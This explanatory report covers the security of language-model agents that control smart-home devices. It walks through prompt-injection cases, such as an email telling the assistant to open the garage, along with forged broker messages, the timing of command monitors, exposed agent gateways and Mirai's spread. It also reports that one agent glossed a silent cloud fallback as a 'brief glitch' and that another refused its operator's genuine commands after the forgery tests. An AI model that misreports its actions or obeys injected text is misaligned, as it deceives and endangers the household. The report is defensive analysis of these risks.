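# Security of AI agents connected to smart-home and IoT devices

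## What is an AI agent in a smart home, and how does it control devices?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through other software, often over many steps. In a smart home, the agent can dim a lamp, start a robot vacuum, turn up the heating or, if the owner allows it, unlock the front door. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a language model with external memory, tools and the ability to plan. All three affect security. Memory keeps information from one day to the next, tools determine what a mistake can affect, and planning means that one sentence from the owner can lead to a series of actions the owner never specified.

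A smart-home agent controls IoT ("Internet of Things") devices, which are everyday objects with a processor and a network connection, such as bulbs, locks, cameras and TV boxes. People automated their homes with these devices for years without language models. An agent adds a program that works out what to do from ordinary language. The home's safety then depends on where that program runs, who can reach it over the network, which devices it may control and what it stores between sessions.

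### The parts of a connected home

Most homes with more than a few smart devices have a hub, the software or box that connects the devices and passes commands to them. Some hubs are built into smart speakers. Home Assistant, a widely used open-source hub, is software that runs on the owner's hardware. A hub typically reaches small sensors and thermostats over a short-range radio standard such as Zigbee, and larger devices over Wi-Fi.

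Many devices also stay connected to their maker's servers, known as the vendor cloud. When someone at work taps "heat" in the maker's phone app, the command goes from the phone to those servers and then to the device at home.

The home router is one reason for this detour. An internet provider usually gives a household one public address, while each device behind the router has a private address that works only inside the home. The router translates between the two, a process called network address translation. When a lamp opens a connection to a server, the router records which device started it and passes the replies back to that device. A connection that starts outside has no such record, so the router drops it unless somebody has set up a rule to forward it. This shields devices from strangers more or less as a side effect. It does not block commands that arrive over a connection the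 device opened itself, or traffic between two devices in the same home.

Inside the home, many programs exchange messages over MQTT, a lightweight protocol. A sensor publishes its reading to a named topic, such as one for the hall temperature, and a server called the broker passes it to every program subscribed to that topic. Commands can travel the same way. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a home with several cooperating agents in which every decision, command and log record went through one broker. They used MQTT because it came with the devices, not for its merits as a channel between agents. They argue that agents normally inherit the protocol this way, even though engineers designed it for sensor readings.

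The agent's side also includes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and a gateway. MCP is a standard way to offer tools and data to a language model, so a hub maker can write one interface that works with Claude, ChatGPT or any other compatible program. A gateway is the network service through which people and programs communicate with a running agent. It receives messages from the owner and from any other person or program that can reach it.

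### One request, from sentence to boiler

Suppose the owner says or types "warm the house before I get home". Products differ in the details, so the steps below follow Home Assistant's documentation where it is precise.

1. The words come in. A chat message is already text. Speech first has to pass a wake-word detector, a small program in the speaker that listens for a phrase such as "Okay Nabu", and then a speech-to-text program. The detector decides only whether somebody is addressing the assistant, and it makes mistakes: Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's own announcements, tell of televisions that turned on the lights with a similar-sounding phrase. The December 2026 release offers, as a preview, a larger model on the owner's hardware that checks the audio a second time.

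2. Fixed sentences get the first try. An owner can write a rule that runs whenever someone says "heating on". Home Assistant's *Ollama*, the manual page for running a language model on a computer at home, explains that the built-in assistant compares a request with these sentences first, and on a match the model never receives it. Nobody has written a rule for this request, so it goes on to the model.

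3. Ordinary code assembles the model's input: the owner's standing instructions, recent messages, the new request, the devices within reach and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. This code decides nothing about heating. The owner has already decided something, though, by choosing which devices appear there. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* gives locks and garage doors as the reason for having that choice at all.

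4. The model decides. "Warm" has to become a temperature, "the house" a set of thermostats and "before I get home" a time. The request contains no time, so the model may first produce a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software executes, to look in the calendar. The answer comes back as more text: the last meeting ends at half past five. The model then produces a second tool call, to set the hall thermostat to 20 degrees at a quarter past five. It has touched no device. It has only named a tool and filled in the blanks.

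5. The hub checks the form of the call and runs it. According to the developer documentation of Home Assistant, its code validates the arguments against the parameters that the tool declares, then returns a result or an error to the model, which can try again. (The sample code there allows ten rounds.) Such a check catches a word where a number belongs. It cannot catch a sensible-looking number that the owner never wanted.

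6. The command travels. In the home that Zhan and colleagues measured, an agent published it to the broker, and a bridging program handed it to Home Assistant, which read the device's state, sent the command and read the state again to confirm the change. For a light, the whole chain took about 117 milliseconds on average, too fast for anyone to step in.

7. The hub's radio message reaches the thermostat, which switches the boiler at the set time. Both merely execute, although a boiler normally has its own temperature cut-out, which works regardless of what any message contains.

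The model makes nearly all the decisions in this chain, and the programs after it carry them out whether they are right or wrong. An attacker who misleads the model can make it issue a well-formed command, which the hub will treat like any other. An attacker who can publish to the broker, or who has the hub's password, can bypass the model and send the command directly. Smart homes had this second weakness long before agents introduced the first.

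### How an agent differs from an automation rule

A conventional automation is a rule that someone writes in advance, such as "At 5 p.m. on weekdays, if a household member's phone has left the office, set the heating to 20 degrees." Anyone who reads the rule can list everything it will do.

An agent works from free text. openHAB, another open-source hub, has an MCP interface whose documentation lists requests such as "Dim the office to 30%" and "Turn off the kitchen light at 10pm tonight". The software matches names loosely, so users don't need to know a lamp's official name. This flexibility is what makes agents appealing, but it also means that each command depends on a guess, usually a good one, about what the user meant.

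The same words can also lead to different actions, because language models commonly choose each word with some randomness and their output depends on the earlier conversation. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a user who asks for milk on the shopping list and then just says "Add rice". The model can interpret the second request because it has also received the first. Without that history, it might respond with a question or use a different list. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent will do next time than it would be for a fixed rule.

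For security, the largest difference is that an agent reads text written by strangers, including emails, invitations, web pages and even device names. The model receives this text and the owner's instructions as one stream, with no label that reliably separates instructions from other content. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats an outsider's text or speech as an instruction. For example, an owner might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one message from a stranger might tell AI assistants to open the garage. If the model follows that instruction, the hub receives a valid tool call from the owner's own agent and opens the door. Researchers have used a calendar invitation to operate real devices in a home. The heating rule above is not vulnerable to prompt injection because it only compares a time and a location with fixed values and takes no text as input.

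### Systems in use in late 2026

Most people who have an agent at home got it through a speaker they already owned. Amazon (2026) says Alexa+, its new assistant based on a language model, has "hundreds of millions" of users, a figure that covers shopping and conversation as well as device control. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) reports that Alexa+ now costs Prime members nothing extra. The $99.99 Echo Dot that Amazon announced in October is the first Dot with a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats, so a household that buys it for music can also use it to connect a lock to Alexa.

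Google has been replacing the older Google Assistant with Gemini for Home since autumn 2025. Users can choose whether to switch until 2 August 2027, when Google will retire Assistant on home devices, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). Google has also opened its platform to other companies' agents. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these agents can control devices and read the home's history through MCP, starting with subscribers to the Premium Advanced plan in the United States. Door locks remain off limits to these agents.

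Home Assistant leaves such limits to the owner. It can pair its built-in voice assistant with a model on a provider's servers or on a computer at home, and it can also act as an MCP server for an outside program such as ChatGPT or Claude. Version 2026.10 made the outside connection easier, and Grumiaux (2026), in *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT*, rightly advised readers to check the access they were granting. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools, one that controls the devices the owner has exposed to voice assistants and another that can read all logs and history and perform any action in the system. By default the main connection offers both, though only to someone who signs in with an administrator account, and the read-only setting is off. If the AI program connects from the cloud, as Claude does even when used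 through the desktop app, the home also has to be reachable from the internet. According to Releasebot, the December release also lets an AI assistant add integrations (the modules that link Home Assistant to a brand or service) and reorganise rooms and devices.

Some personal agents can control a home, although that isn't their main purpose. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, runs continuously on the owner's machine and takes requests through WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and similar apps. Foroudian, in *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*, lists durable memory, scheduled tasks, code execution and actions triggered from the web among its features. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), the notes for an October release, describes an easier way to find installed "skills", the add-on packages that teach the agent new tasks. Hermes Agent, a rival from Nous Research, takes little work to connect to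 a home. The owner creates a long-lived access token in Home Assistant and pastes it into a settings file, and that single token activates both the message link and the device controls. The program that reads the owner's messages and runs code can then also control the heating.

An agent can run on a user's own machine while its model runs elsewhere. In Zhan and colleagues' test home, the main agent was an OpenClaw program on a Mac mini in the house, but its model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran on a provider's servers. They also measured how much this placement matters.

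Some products are marketed as providing the whole arrangement in one purchase. Zhan and colleagues mention the SwitchBot AI Hub, which its maker advertises as having local AI. *Tu Smart Home con un agente de IA* (TitoTB, 2026), a Spanish hobbyist's post of 4 December, presents HomeClaw, from Linknlink, as the easiest way to run a smart home with an agent. The phrase "local AI" may mislead buyers, because AI that runs on a device can do far less than a language model that plans and acts without leaving the house. For example, the new Echo Dot has an AI accelerator chip, which Amazon describes as detecting conversation and filtering out background noise.

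### Attackers, and harm without one

Zhan and colleagues assume three kinds of attacker: one with remote access to the network, one with physical access to a machine, and a rogue agent among the legitimate ones. They leave out prompt injection because it does not depend on where the agent runs. That is reasonable for their measurements, but for a household it omits the attacker who needs the least access. Their "remote" category also groups attackers outside the router with those behind it, though their positions are quite different. A list of five attackers is more useful for a home.

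- Someone who can only send content. This person has no password and no connection to the home, and works through an email, an invitation, a web page or a voice within earshot of a microphone. Everything depends on the agent reading or hearing it and then acting on it.
- Someone on the internet, who looks for a gateway, broker or hub that answers from outside, or who signs in to a vendor cloud with a stolen password. The model may play no part in the attack.
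- Someone on the home network, perhaps a guest with the Wi-Fi password or, more often, a cheap device that criminals already control. Address translation does not help here. A home model server is a good example of what such an attacker might find, since Home Assistant has to reach it over the network and Home Assistant notes that the field for its access key can stay empty if the server requires none.
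- Someone with a device in hand: a burglar with a stolen phone, a visitor with a USB cable, the buyer of a second-hand hub that still holds its old owner's credentials.
- A rogue component, meaning a skill, an integration or a device that is malicious from the start or becomes so with an update. The owner installs it willingly. Since November 2026, Home Assistant has included a Marketplace for community-made add-ons, and the notice that users must accept there, which Releasebot reproduces, warns that the project does not test or audit them and that they run inside Home Assistant itself.

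An attacker can use one of these positions to gain another. Someone who sends content to an agent might get it to install a rogue skill, and a compromised TV box gives an attacker on the internet access to the home network.

An agent can also cause harm through its own error, without any attacker. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), who tested agents inside Home Assistant in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, give the example of a house with several robot vacuums docked on different floors. Changing a vacuum's status is easy, but the agent must first work out which one the user meant, and a command sent to the wrong vacuum is still valid. The researchers also bypassed Home Assistant's restricted interface for language models, which excludes administrative tasks, because they wanted their agents to have more autonomy. Many owners will want the same. A strong password keeps strangers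 out of such a system, but it does not stop an authorised agent from turning off the wrong heater in winter.

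## Is it safer to run the agent at home or in the cloud?

Neither option is safer in every respect. An agent on the owner's hardware can keep device traffic inside the house and continue working when a provider's servers fail. But many such agents still send the owner's messages to a model in the cloud, and the smallest models that run on home hardware pick the wrong device much more often than the better large models do.

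### Three placements

An agent's program and its model can run on different machines. In a cloud-hosted setup, both run on a provider's servers, and commands reach the devices over the internet. In a home-hosted setup, both run on hardware in the house. A mixed setup either runs the program at home and the model in the cloud, or uses a small model at home that forwards difficult requests to a larger one in the cloud.

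| Placement | Who sees the data | Where rules can apply | What stops when the internet connection drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted | The agent's provider, and often the device makers too | On the provider's servers, which every command passes through | The whole agent; wall switches and automations on a local hub continue |
| Home-hosted | Whoever has access to the machines at home | In the hub, the broker and the agent's own machine | Remote access and online information; local devices still respond |
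| Mixed | The model's provider sees all text sent to the model; device traffic can stay at home | At home, before a command reaches a device, and at the provider, on the model's input and output | New requests that need the cloud model; the hub's fixed sentences and automations continue |

A cloud provider can introduce a rule for all its customers on the same day, while the owner of a home-hosted agent has to configure each machine themselves. Setups that run partly at home and partly in the cloud are harder to judge, but Zhan and colleagues expect them to combine the weaknesses of both unless someone divides the work carefully.

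Cloud failures have already disabled devices in homes with working internet connections. On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud service had a fault in the system that turns web addresses into network addresses. *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (Chan, 2025) reported complaints that Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working. *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reported that the same outage left some of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds stuck upright and others overheating. Alexa lost its connection to Ring again on 23 July 2026, according to *Amazon Alexa was down* (Younker, 2026). There was no sign of an attack in the 2025 case, but a household that relies on its doorbell camera loses it whether or not an attack caused the outage.

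### A test home with three agents

Zhan and colleagues measured some of these differences in a home they used every day. A Mac mini ran the main agent and the broker, an Android phone ran a second agent, and a small Intel computer ran a third, along with the program that passed commands from the broker to Home Assistant. Together, the agents controlled five lights and three switches and could use a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. The machines communicated over an encrypted private network set up with Tailscale, so the broker was not reachable from the public internet.

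The researchers call this arrangement "edge-local", meaning home-hosted, but by their own definitions it was mixed. All three agents used models that run on their providers' servers: Claude for the main agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro for the one on the phone, and GPT-5.2 for the one on the Intel computer. The measurements therefore show how messages and commands travel inside a house, but they show much less about a home where the model also runs locally.

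### Can a monitor stop a bad command in time?

The researchers timed 150 commands, from when an agent published a message to when Home Assistant confirmed that the device had changed. The commands took 116.7 milliseconds on average, and 95% took no more than 152 milliseconds. On average, the message took 36.4 milliseconds to reach the broker. Home Assistant then took 28.6 to read the device's state, 27.6 to send the command and 24.1 to confirm the result. These times exclude the model's decision, which usually takes much longer than all the later steps combined.

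From these figures, Zhan and colleagues conclude that a program could watch commands and intercept dangerous ones. A door lock takes about 500 milliseconds to turn. If the command is fully recorded after 117 milliseconds, about 383 remain before the bolt has moved all the way, or 348 on a slow run. But a solid-state relay, an electronic switch without moving parts, takes less than 5 milliseconds, so it has switched on the heater or pump before Home Assistant finishes confirming the command.

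But a monitor that sees the unlock command in time must still decide that the command is wrong and send another to reverse it. The second command takes the same route and, on the average figures, would need about 93 milliseconds to reach the lock. That leaves a monitor that waits for the full record around 290 milliseconds to decide. Ordinary code can apply a rule such as "never unlock after midnight" in that time, but a person can't, and neither can a second language model, since even fast small models take most of a second to answer. The lock must also accept a reversal while its motor is still turning. Nobody tested this, as the test home had no lock and the timed commands switched a light.

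It is safer to check a command before the device carries it out. Home Assistant already reads the device's state before it sends a command, and a program at that point could hold an unlock request until a rule or the owner approves it. The protection then doesn't depend on how fast the device acts, so the relay is protected as well as the lock is. This also works for a cloud-hosted agent, as long as its commands have no other route to the device.

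### Complete records that anyone on the broker can forge

After a break-in, an owner would want to know which agent unlocked the door and why. Zhan and colleagues checked 100 legitimate commands of five types, and each included the sender, time, ID number, message type and details of the action.

They then sent the broker four kinds of bad message: a command with no sender, a command under another agent's name, a copy of an old command, and a command published directly to a safety-critical topic, bypassing the agents. The broker accepted all four. The researchers don't say how many attempts they made, but a broker that never checks for forgery will accept a forged message every time, so repeating the tests would have added little.

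Each message carries whatever sender name the sender fills in. The records were complete because the agents were honest, and a forged unlock command would have appeared in them under an innocent agent's name. To forge one, an attacker needs the broker's password or control of a machine that has it. Any rogue component connected to the broker could do this.

Signed messages and separate permissions for each topic would remove most of this weakness. Both are old techniques, but the researchers found neither in the agent frameworks they used. The weakness arises because several programs share one channel and are all trusted equally. This setup is common in homes, but an agent can run at home without it.

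### What leaves the house

The researchers recorded all network traffic on the Intel computer for ten minutes while it handled 50 published messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands. It sent 0 bytes to outside addresses. For comparison, ten calls to OpenAI's cloud servers sent 64,981 bytes. A cloud call for one device command sent about 3,244 bytes over the internet, while a local command of the same type moved about 805 bytes within the home's private network.

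The measurement of zero outside traffic shows only that sensor readings and commands can stay in the house when the broker runs there. The session cannot have included any decision by the Intel computer's own agent, because that agent used a cloud model. In normal use, each agent sends its provider the owner's request and whatever information about the home the model needs. The test home also forwarded the agents' messages to Telegram, whose servers are outside the house, so that a person could supervise the agents.

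The cloud comparison is also loose, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares 280 small local operations with ten calls to a model, which do different work. In their discussion, they give the cloud traffic as 65 KB per planning cycle, but in their results that is the total for ten operations, or about 6.5 KB each. In any case, bytes are a poor measure of privacy, because a 31-byte message such as "The house is empty until Sunday" can reveal when a home is unoccupied.

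Owners of personal agents can easily miss that their data is going to an outside provider, because they see the program running on their own computer. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, warns in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that OpenClaw may send messages, files and emails to an outside model provider without the user's knowledge. Researchers tend to assume that local processing protects privacy. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (2026), a review of published designs, found seven that keep both reasoning and device control on local hardware, only one of which came with a direct measurement of privacy.

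### Cloud fallback

A household that runs its model locally can still send data out through cloud fallback, the automatic switch from the local model to one on a provider's servers. Zhan and colleagues triggered a fallback by sending the phone's agent 109 KB of sensor data, more than its model could take in. The model returned an error, and OpenClaw passed the request to Anthropic's servers.

The owner received no notice of the switch to the cloud. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", the messages on the broker looked the same as before, and no audit record showed the change. The researchers detected it from the network traffic, which contained ten lookups of Anthropic's server address where the baseline had none. They point out that an attacker could trigger the same switch by overloading the agent. The data would go to the provider rather than the attacker, but this would still violate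 the privacy promised to the owner.

The paper refers to the phone's "local model" but lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cloud model, for that phone, so it is unclear where the request was being handled. If Gemini was handling it, the data moved from one provider to another and had never been confined to the house. The missing notice is a problem either way, though the evidence for it is a single forced event.

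OpenClaw now behaves differently. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, input that exceeds the model's limit normally no longer causes a switch, and in a private chat the user gets a notice that names both models and the reason. Some gaps remain:

- OpenClaw leaves the notice out of group chats, so a family that shares one chat with its agent won't see it. It doesn't read the notice aloud either.
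- Timeouts and overload still trigger a fallback. Somebody on the home network who keeps a local model server busy might be able to force one.
- A list of permitted models does not restrict the fallbacks, because OpenClaw treats a configured fallback as the owner's deliberate choice.
- A model that the user picks by hand for a conversation has no fallback, but a scheduled task follows the configured list unless it has an empty list of its own. The job that runs at 3 a.m. may therefore use the cloud when the daytime conversation would not.

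Leaving the fallback list empty solves most of this, because the agent then reports a failure instead of trying another model. Owners who need more certainty can use separate equipment to block the agent's outgoing connections. IMDA recommends keeping outbound controls and logging where the agent cannot change them, so that it cannot lift its own restrictions.

### When the network fails

To see what happens when an agent loses its connection, Zhan and colleagues turned off the phone's Wi-Fi and made it reach the broker through a USB cable. The first message got through after 35.7 seconds, of which the network and the encrypted link took 33.6. In a separate test of 50 interruptions, reconnecting to the broker itself took 9.3 milliseconds on average, so better messaging software would hardly shorten the delay. The researchers regard 35.7 seconds as an upper bound because the USB link is a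 developer's tool, and they expect a phone that switches to mobile data to recover sooner.

During the blackout, nobody could monitor the phone's agent, and it could not publish records. It could not operate the lights either, because those commands go through the same broker. An attacker who can disrupt the Wi-Fi could create such a gap on purpose, but the risk is limited to two cases. The agent might act just before the break, so that the record arrives more than half a minute late, or it might have a second route to a device.

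The researchers later added an agent with such a route. It ran on another phone and operated device makers' apps through the screen, because those devices offered no other interface. On mobile data, an app like that could keep controlling a device through the vendor cloud while the broker recorded nothing. Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents postpone safety-critical actions when the network is unstable. This would help with the first case but not with an agent that an attacker already controls.

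An ordinary restart can also erase records. IMDA notes that OpenClaw, by default, writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears each time it restarts. A power cut could therefore erase the record of what the agent did just before it. A cloud provider's log would survive the power cut, but it covers only the commands that went through the provider.

### The agent that refused its owner's commands

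Two of the problems in the test home were accidents. In the first, after receiving fake messages in the forgery tests, the main agent began to treat everything on the broker as potentially hostile and refused genuine commands from its operator. The researchers had to confirm through Telegram that the commands were real.

An attacker could exploit this with obviously fake messages, which would be enough to make the agent stop responding, perhaps on a night when the heating needs adjusting. Zhan and colleagues saw this happen once and did not run a controlled test. The agent's reaction was fairly sensible, since it could not tell real messages from fake ones on that channel, and a conventional program would have carried out both. The owner of such an agent needs a second way to reach it and a thermostat that still works by hand.

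The other accident happened because the agents had no shared record of the state of the home or of their tasks. They copied this information into messages to one another, and within minutes the copies differed. One agent took part in an experiment through the broker, but its own Telegram conversation contained no record of it. In an ordinary home, one agent might act as if everyone is out after another has learned that someone came back. The researchers added a shared, version-controlled record, maintained by an agent that cannot control any device, but did not measure how well it worked.

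### What a smaller model gives up

Running the model at home as well would keep the owner's requests in the house. The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the model. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models of different sizes on 2,000 requests in Chinese, English and French, along with a description of the devices in a simulated home. An answer was correct if it named exactly the right devices, or if the model held back when the request was ambiguous or impossible. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training; "4B" means four billion.

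| Model | Where it ran | Correct on devices | Understood the request, as judged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Local | 63.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with extra training | Local | 84.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Local | 85.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Local | 87.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview | Provider's servers | 74.7% | 69.8% |

The small model was wrong about devices in more than a third of cases. Training it on a thousand examples, all in Chinese, closed most of the gap with the large local models, but the same kind of training made another small model, Gemma-4-E2B, worse. The large local models beat DeepSeek's cloud model, but Wu and colleagues tested no cloud model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the result doesn't show that home models have caught up with cloud models in general. They also ran the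 test on a workstation with a high-end graphics card, which few homes have.

SmartIntent includes ordinary code that rejects a command if the device doesn't exist or can't do what the model asked. In a separate test on small local machines, 98% of the model's answers passed this check after training, up from about 83% before. A rejected command is an inconvenience, but this kind of check can't catch more dangerous errors, such as a valid command to the wrong heater.

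Response times alone do not determine whether the agent should run at home or in the cloud. The trained model took about 1.6 seconds per request, or 3 seconds when the description of the home was longer. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), assistants with cloud models averaged 4.97 seconds. They were faster than the local assistants, but their response times varied more with the network. *SWARM-LLM* (2026) split 50 questions between local and cloud models, sending 28% to the cloud. This averaged 5.08 seconds, compared with 4.47 for the cloud alone, so the privacy gain came with a small delay. The studies used tasks and machines that differ too much to rank their results against each other.

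Larger models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 models that anyone can download and run, most of them small enough for a good home computer. The tests used simulated email, chat, banking and travel tools, with an attacker's instructions hidden in the content. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time on average. In the Qwen3 family, the rate rose with size, from 7% for the smallest model to 30% for the largest. This may be partly because weak models fail at the attacker's tasks as well as their owner's. The smallest Qwen3 completed only 14% of its owner's tasks under attack.

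OpenClaw gives its users the opposite advice, that smaller and older models are "markedly easier to steer". Both can be right, because Xu and colleagues compared downloadable models with one another, while someone choosing a model for OpenClaw is often comparing them with the best cloud models. The type of attack also matters. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that larger versions of two older model families better resisted open attempts to extract information or override instructions, but that larger models could be more vulnerable to hidden instructions that looked like the user's own.

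Training probably matters more than size alone. In tests by Xu and colleagues, fewer attacks succeeded against the 9B model of the newer Qwen3.5 family than against the 4B one. *RAISED* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a later model that a powerful home computer can run, had low attack success rates on two test suites without added defences. An owner choosing a local model can't infer its resistance from its size and needs test results for that particular model.

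### Does architecture matter more than the model?

The experiments by Zhan and colleagues cannot support their conclusion that deployment architecture "determines security posture more than any model-level or prompt-level mitigation". To support it, they would have had to vary both the architecture and the protection of the model, then compare the effects. They did not vary the protection, and they excluded prompt injection, the attack that such protection is mainly meant to stop. They also built no fixes apart from the shared record, so it remains unknown how much a better architecture would have helped.

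They illustrate their claim by comparing a well-protected cloud agent, which still sends data out with every request, with an unprotected home agent, which sends none. This is a fair point about privacy. But the unprotected agent might also follow an instruction in a stranger's email to unlock the door, and it could do this without sending any data out of the house.

The choice of model makes a large difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents based on 13 models, in settings that included home automation. On the same set of scenarios, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the agent's previous conversation, which a stranger normally couldn't, and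 newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The competition also didn't compare running agents at home with running them in the cloud, so it can't reverse the ranking of the two, which the test home can't establish either.

Zhan and colleagues' claim is better supported if "architecture" includes the code between the model and the devices. Xu and colleagues built such a layer. Their program decides which changes it will make before it reads any outside content. Ordinary code then permits a change only if the user's request names every person, object or amount that the change affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Earlier defences that let the agent's own model write the security rules did worse, and attacks got through one of them on 14 of the 15 models. The new layer also needed less computing, using about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task compared with 28,000 for the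 unprotected agent. This weakens Zhan and colleagues' argument that home hardware is too limited for full protection.

The same code would work in a house or in a data centre, but it makes the agent less useful. Under attack, the agents completed 29% of their users' tasks with it and 50% without it. Nobody has tried it on home devices, where people rarely name things exactly. "Warm the house before I get home" does not mention a thermostat, so the agent would probably have to ask which one to use. The code also leaves dates and times unprotected, so a false entry in the owner's calendar could still change when the boiler comes on.

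## How can an outsider reach the agent or the devices over the network?

The code that Xu and colleagues built limits what an agent does after it reads a stranger's text. It doesn't protect against a stranger who logs in to the agent as its owner or sends commands directly to the devices. An outsider can reach the agent or the devices through a port the owner opened to the internet, a badly configured proxy or tunnel, a web page in the owner's browser, an infected device in the same home, or the device maker's cloud. The home router blocks none of these, because either the owner has made an exception for the traffic or the connection started inside the house.

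### A port opened to the internet

A port is a numbered entrance on a computer where a program waits for connections. An owner who wants to check the heating from work can set the router to forward one port to the hub. Some cameras and video recorders set up this forwarding on their own, using a protocol called UPnP that many routers accept without the owner's approval. Once the port is forwarded, anyone on the internet can connect to the program, and only its login keeps strangers out.

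IPv4, the older and still very common form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a single well-connected computer can try them all within hours. An agent or device exposed to the internet can therefore be found, though people who expose one tend to assume it won't be. In 2016 the Mirai malware relied on this to turn cameras, video recorders and routers into a botnet, a set of compromised devices under common control, and used them to flood websites with traffic.

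*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the botnet's growth from seven months of data. The data came mainly from a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses whose incoming traffic the researchers could record. They could distinguish Mirai's probes from other internet scanning because a normally random number in each probe was identical to the destination address.

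A device infected with the Mirai malware probed random addresses for Telnet, an old service that lets someone type commands to a machine over the network. When a device answered, the malware tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, it sent the address and password to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began scanning too.

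Ten guesses were enough because manufacturers had shipped many devices with the same few logins. Most owners never changed them, and many probably didn't know that their camera had a Telnet service. If all 62 logins were equally likely to be tried, one visit had about a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly for a device whose login was on the list. With thousands of bots scanning, another visit soon followed.

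Antonakakis and colleagues found 834 devices scanning within the first minute on 1 August 2016, 11,000 infected after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, when its attack on the news site Krebs on Security exceeded 600 gigabits per second, among the largest on record at the time. It peaked at 600,000 devices at the end of November, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in the service internet providers use to manage customers' routers. By late February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000. The steepest falls were in a few providers' networks, which suggests those providers had acted against it.

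Restarting a device removed Mirai, because the malware deleted its own file and existed only in working memory. But a restart didn't change the password, so Mirai could infect the same device again.

### How many OpenClaw gateways can strangers reach?

Scanning finds agents just as well. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 OpenClaw instances on the public internet on 31 January 2026, even though OpenClaw's gateway by default accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. For a gateway on a remote machine, the project's documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link that requires a login to that machine.

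Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for web pages with the control panel's title. It used the project's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it may have missed installations that already used the name OpenClaw. Soon after, Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* totaled the installations that the security firm Bitsight observed over nearly two weeks. Another firm, SecurityScorecard, refreshed its data every 15 minutes, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, a comparison by the security company Penligent, and The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* report different figures from it. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a later count.

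| Date in 2026 | Scanner | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Web pages with the control panel's title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Instances observed during the period | More than 30,000 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, as in Techzine | Internet addresses with a control panel | 28,663 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, as in Penligent | Internet addresses with a control panel | 42,900 |
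| February | SecurityScorecard, as in The Register | Instances | More than 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | Instances that answered a probe that day | 63,070 |

These numbers don't form a trend. CyberDesserts describes a sharp fall since the February peak, but the March figure is also almost three times what Censys found in January using a different method. Address counts are also a poor measure of how many machines there are. Because providers keep giving their customers new addresses, Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, although the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. To measure its size, they instead counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

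It is also unclear how many of these gateways are in homes. According to CyberDesserts, most of the machines in the March count also accepted SSH connections from the internet, and about half ran web servers. These machines look more like rented servers than home computers. An agent on a rented server can still control a home's devices if the owner has given it an access token for the hub.

### Reachable and exploitable

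An outsider who can connect to a gateway must still get past its login to exploit it, if it has one. In January, when the project was still called Clawdbot, more than 900 gateways had no authentication, according to *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, a security alert from the University of Hong Kong's ITS. This number is much smaller than those in the table, but more worrying because using these gateways took no skill.

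Other gateways had a login but ran software with known flaws. Techzine reports that 12,812 of the instances SecurityScorecard found were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on the machine. That is 45% of the 28,663 addresses, but less than a third of the 40,000 instances in the headline. Penligent gives 15,200 out of 42,900 addresses, or 35%. Techzine attributes the danger to vulnerable software versions, but a version number doesn't show whether an attacker could meet the other conditions for using a flaw. For the best-known OpenClaw flaw of that winter, the owner had to open a link first.

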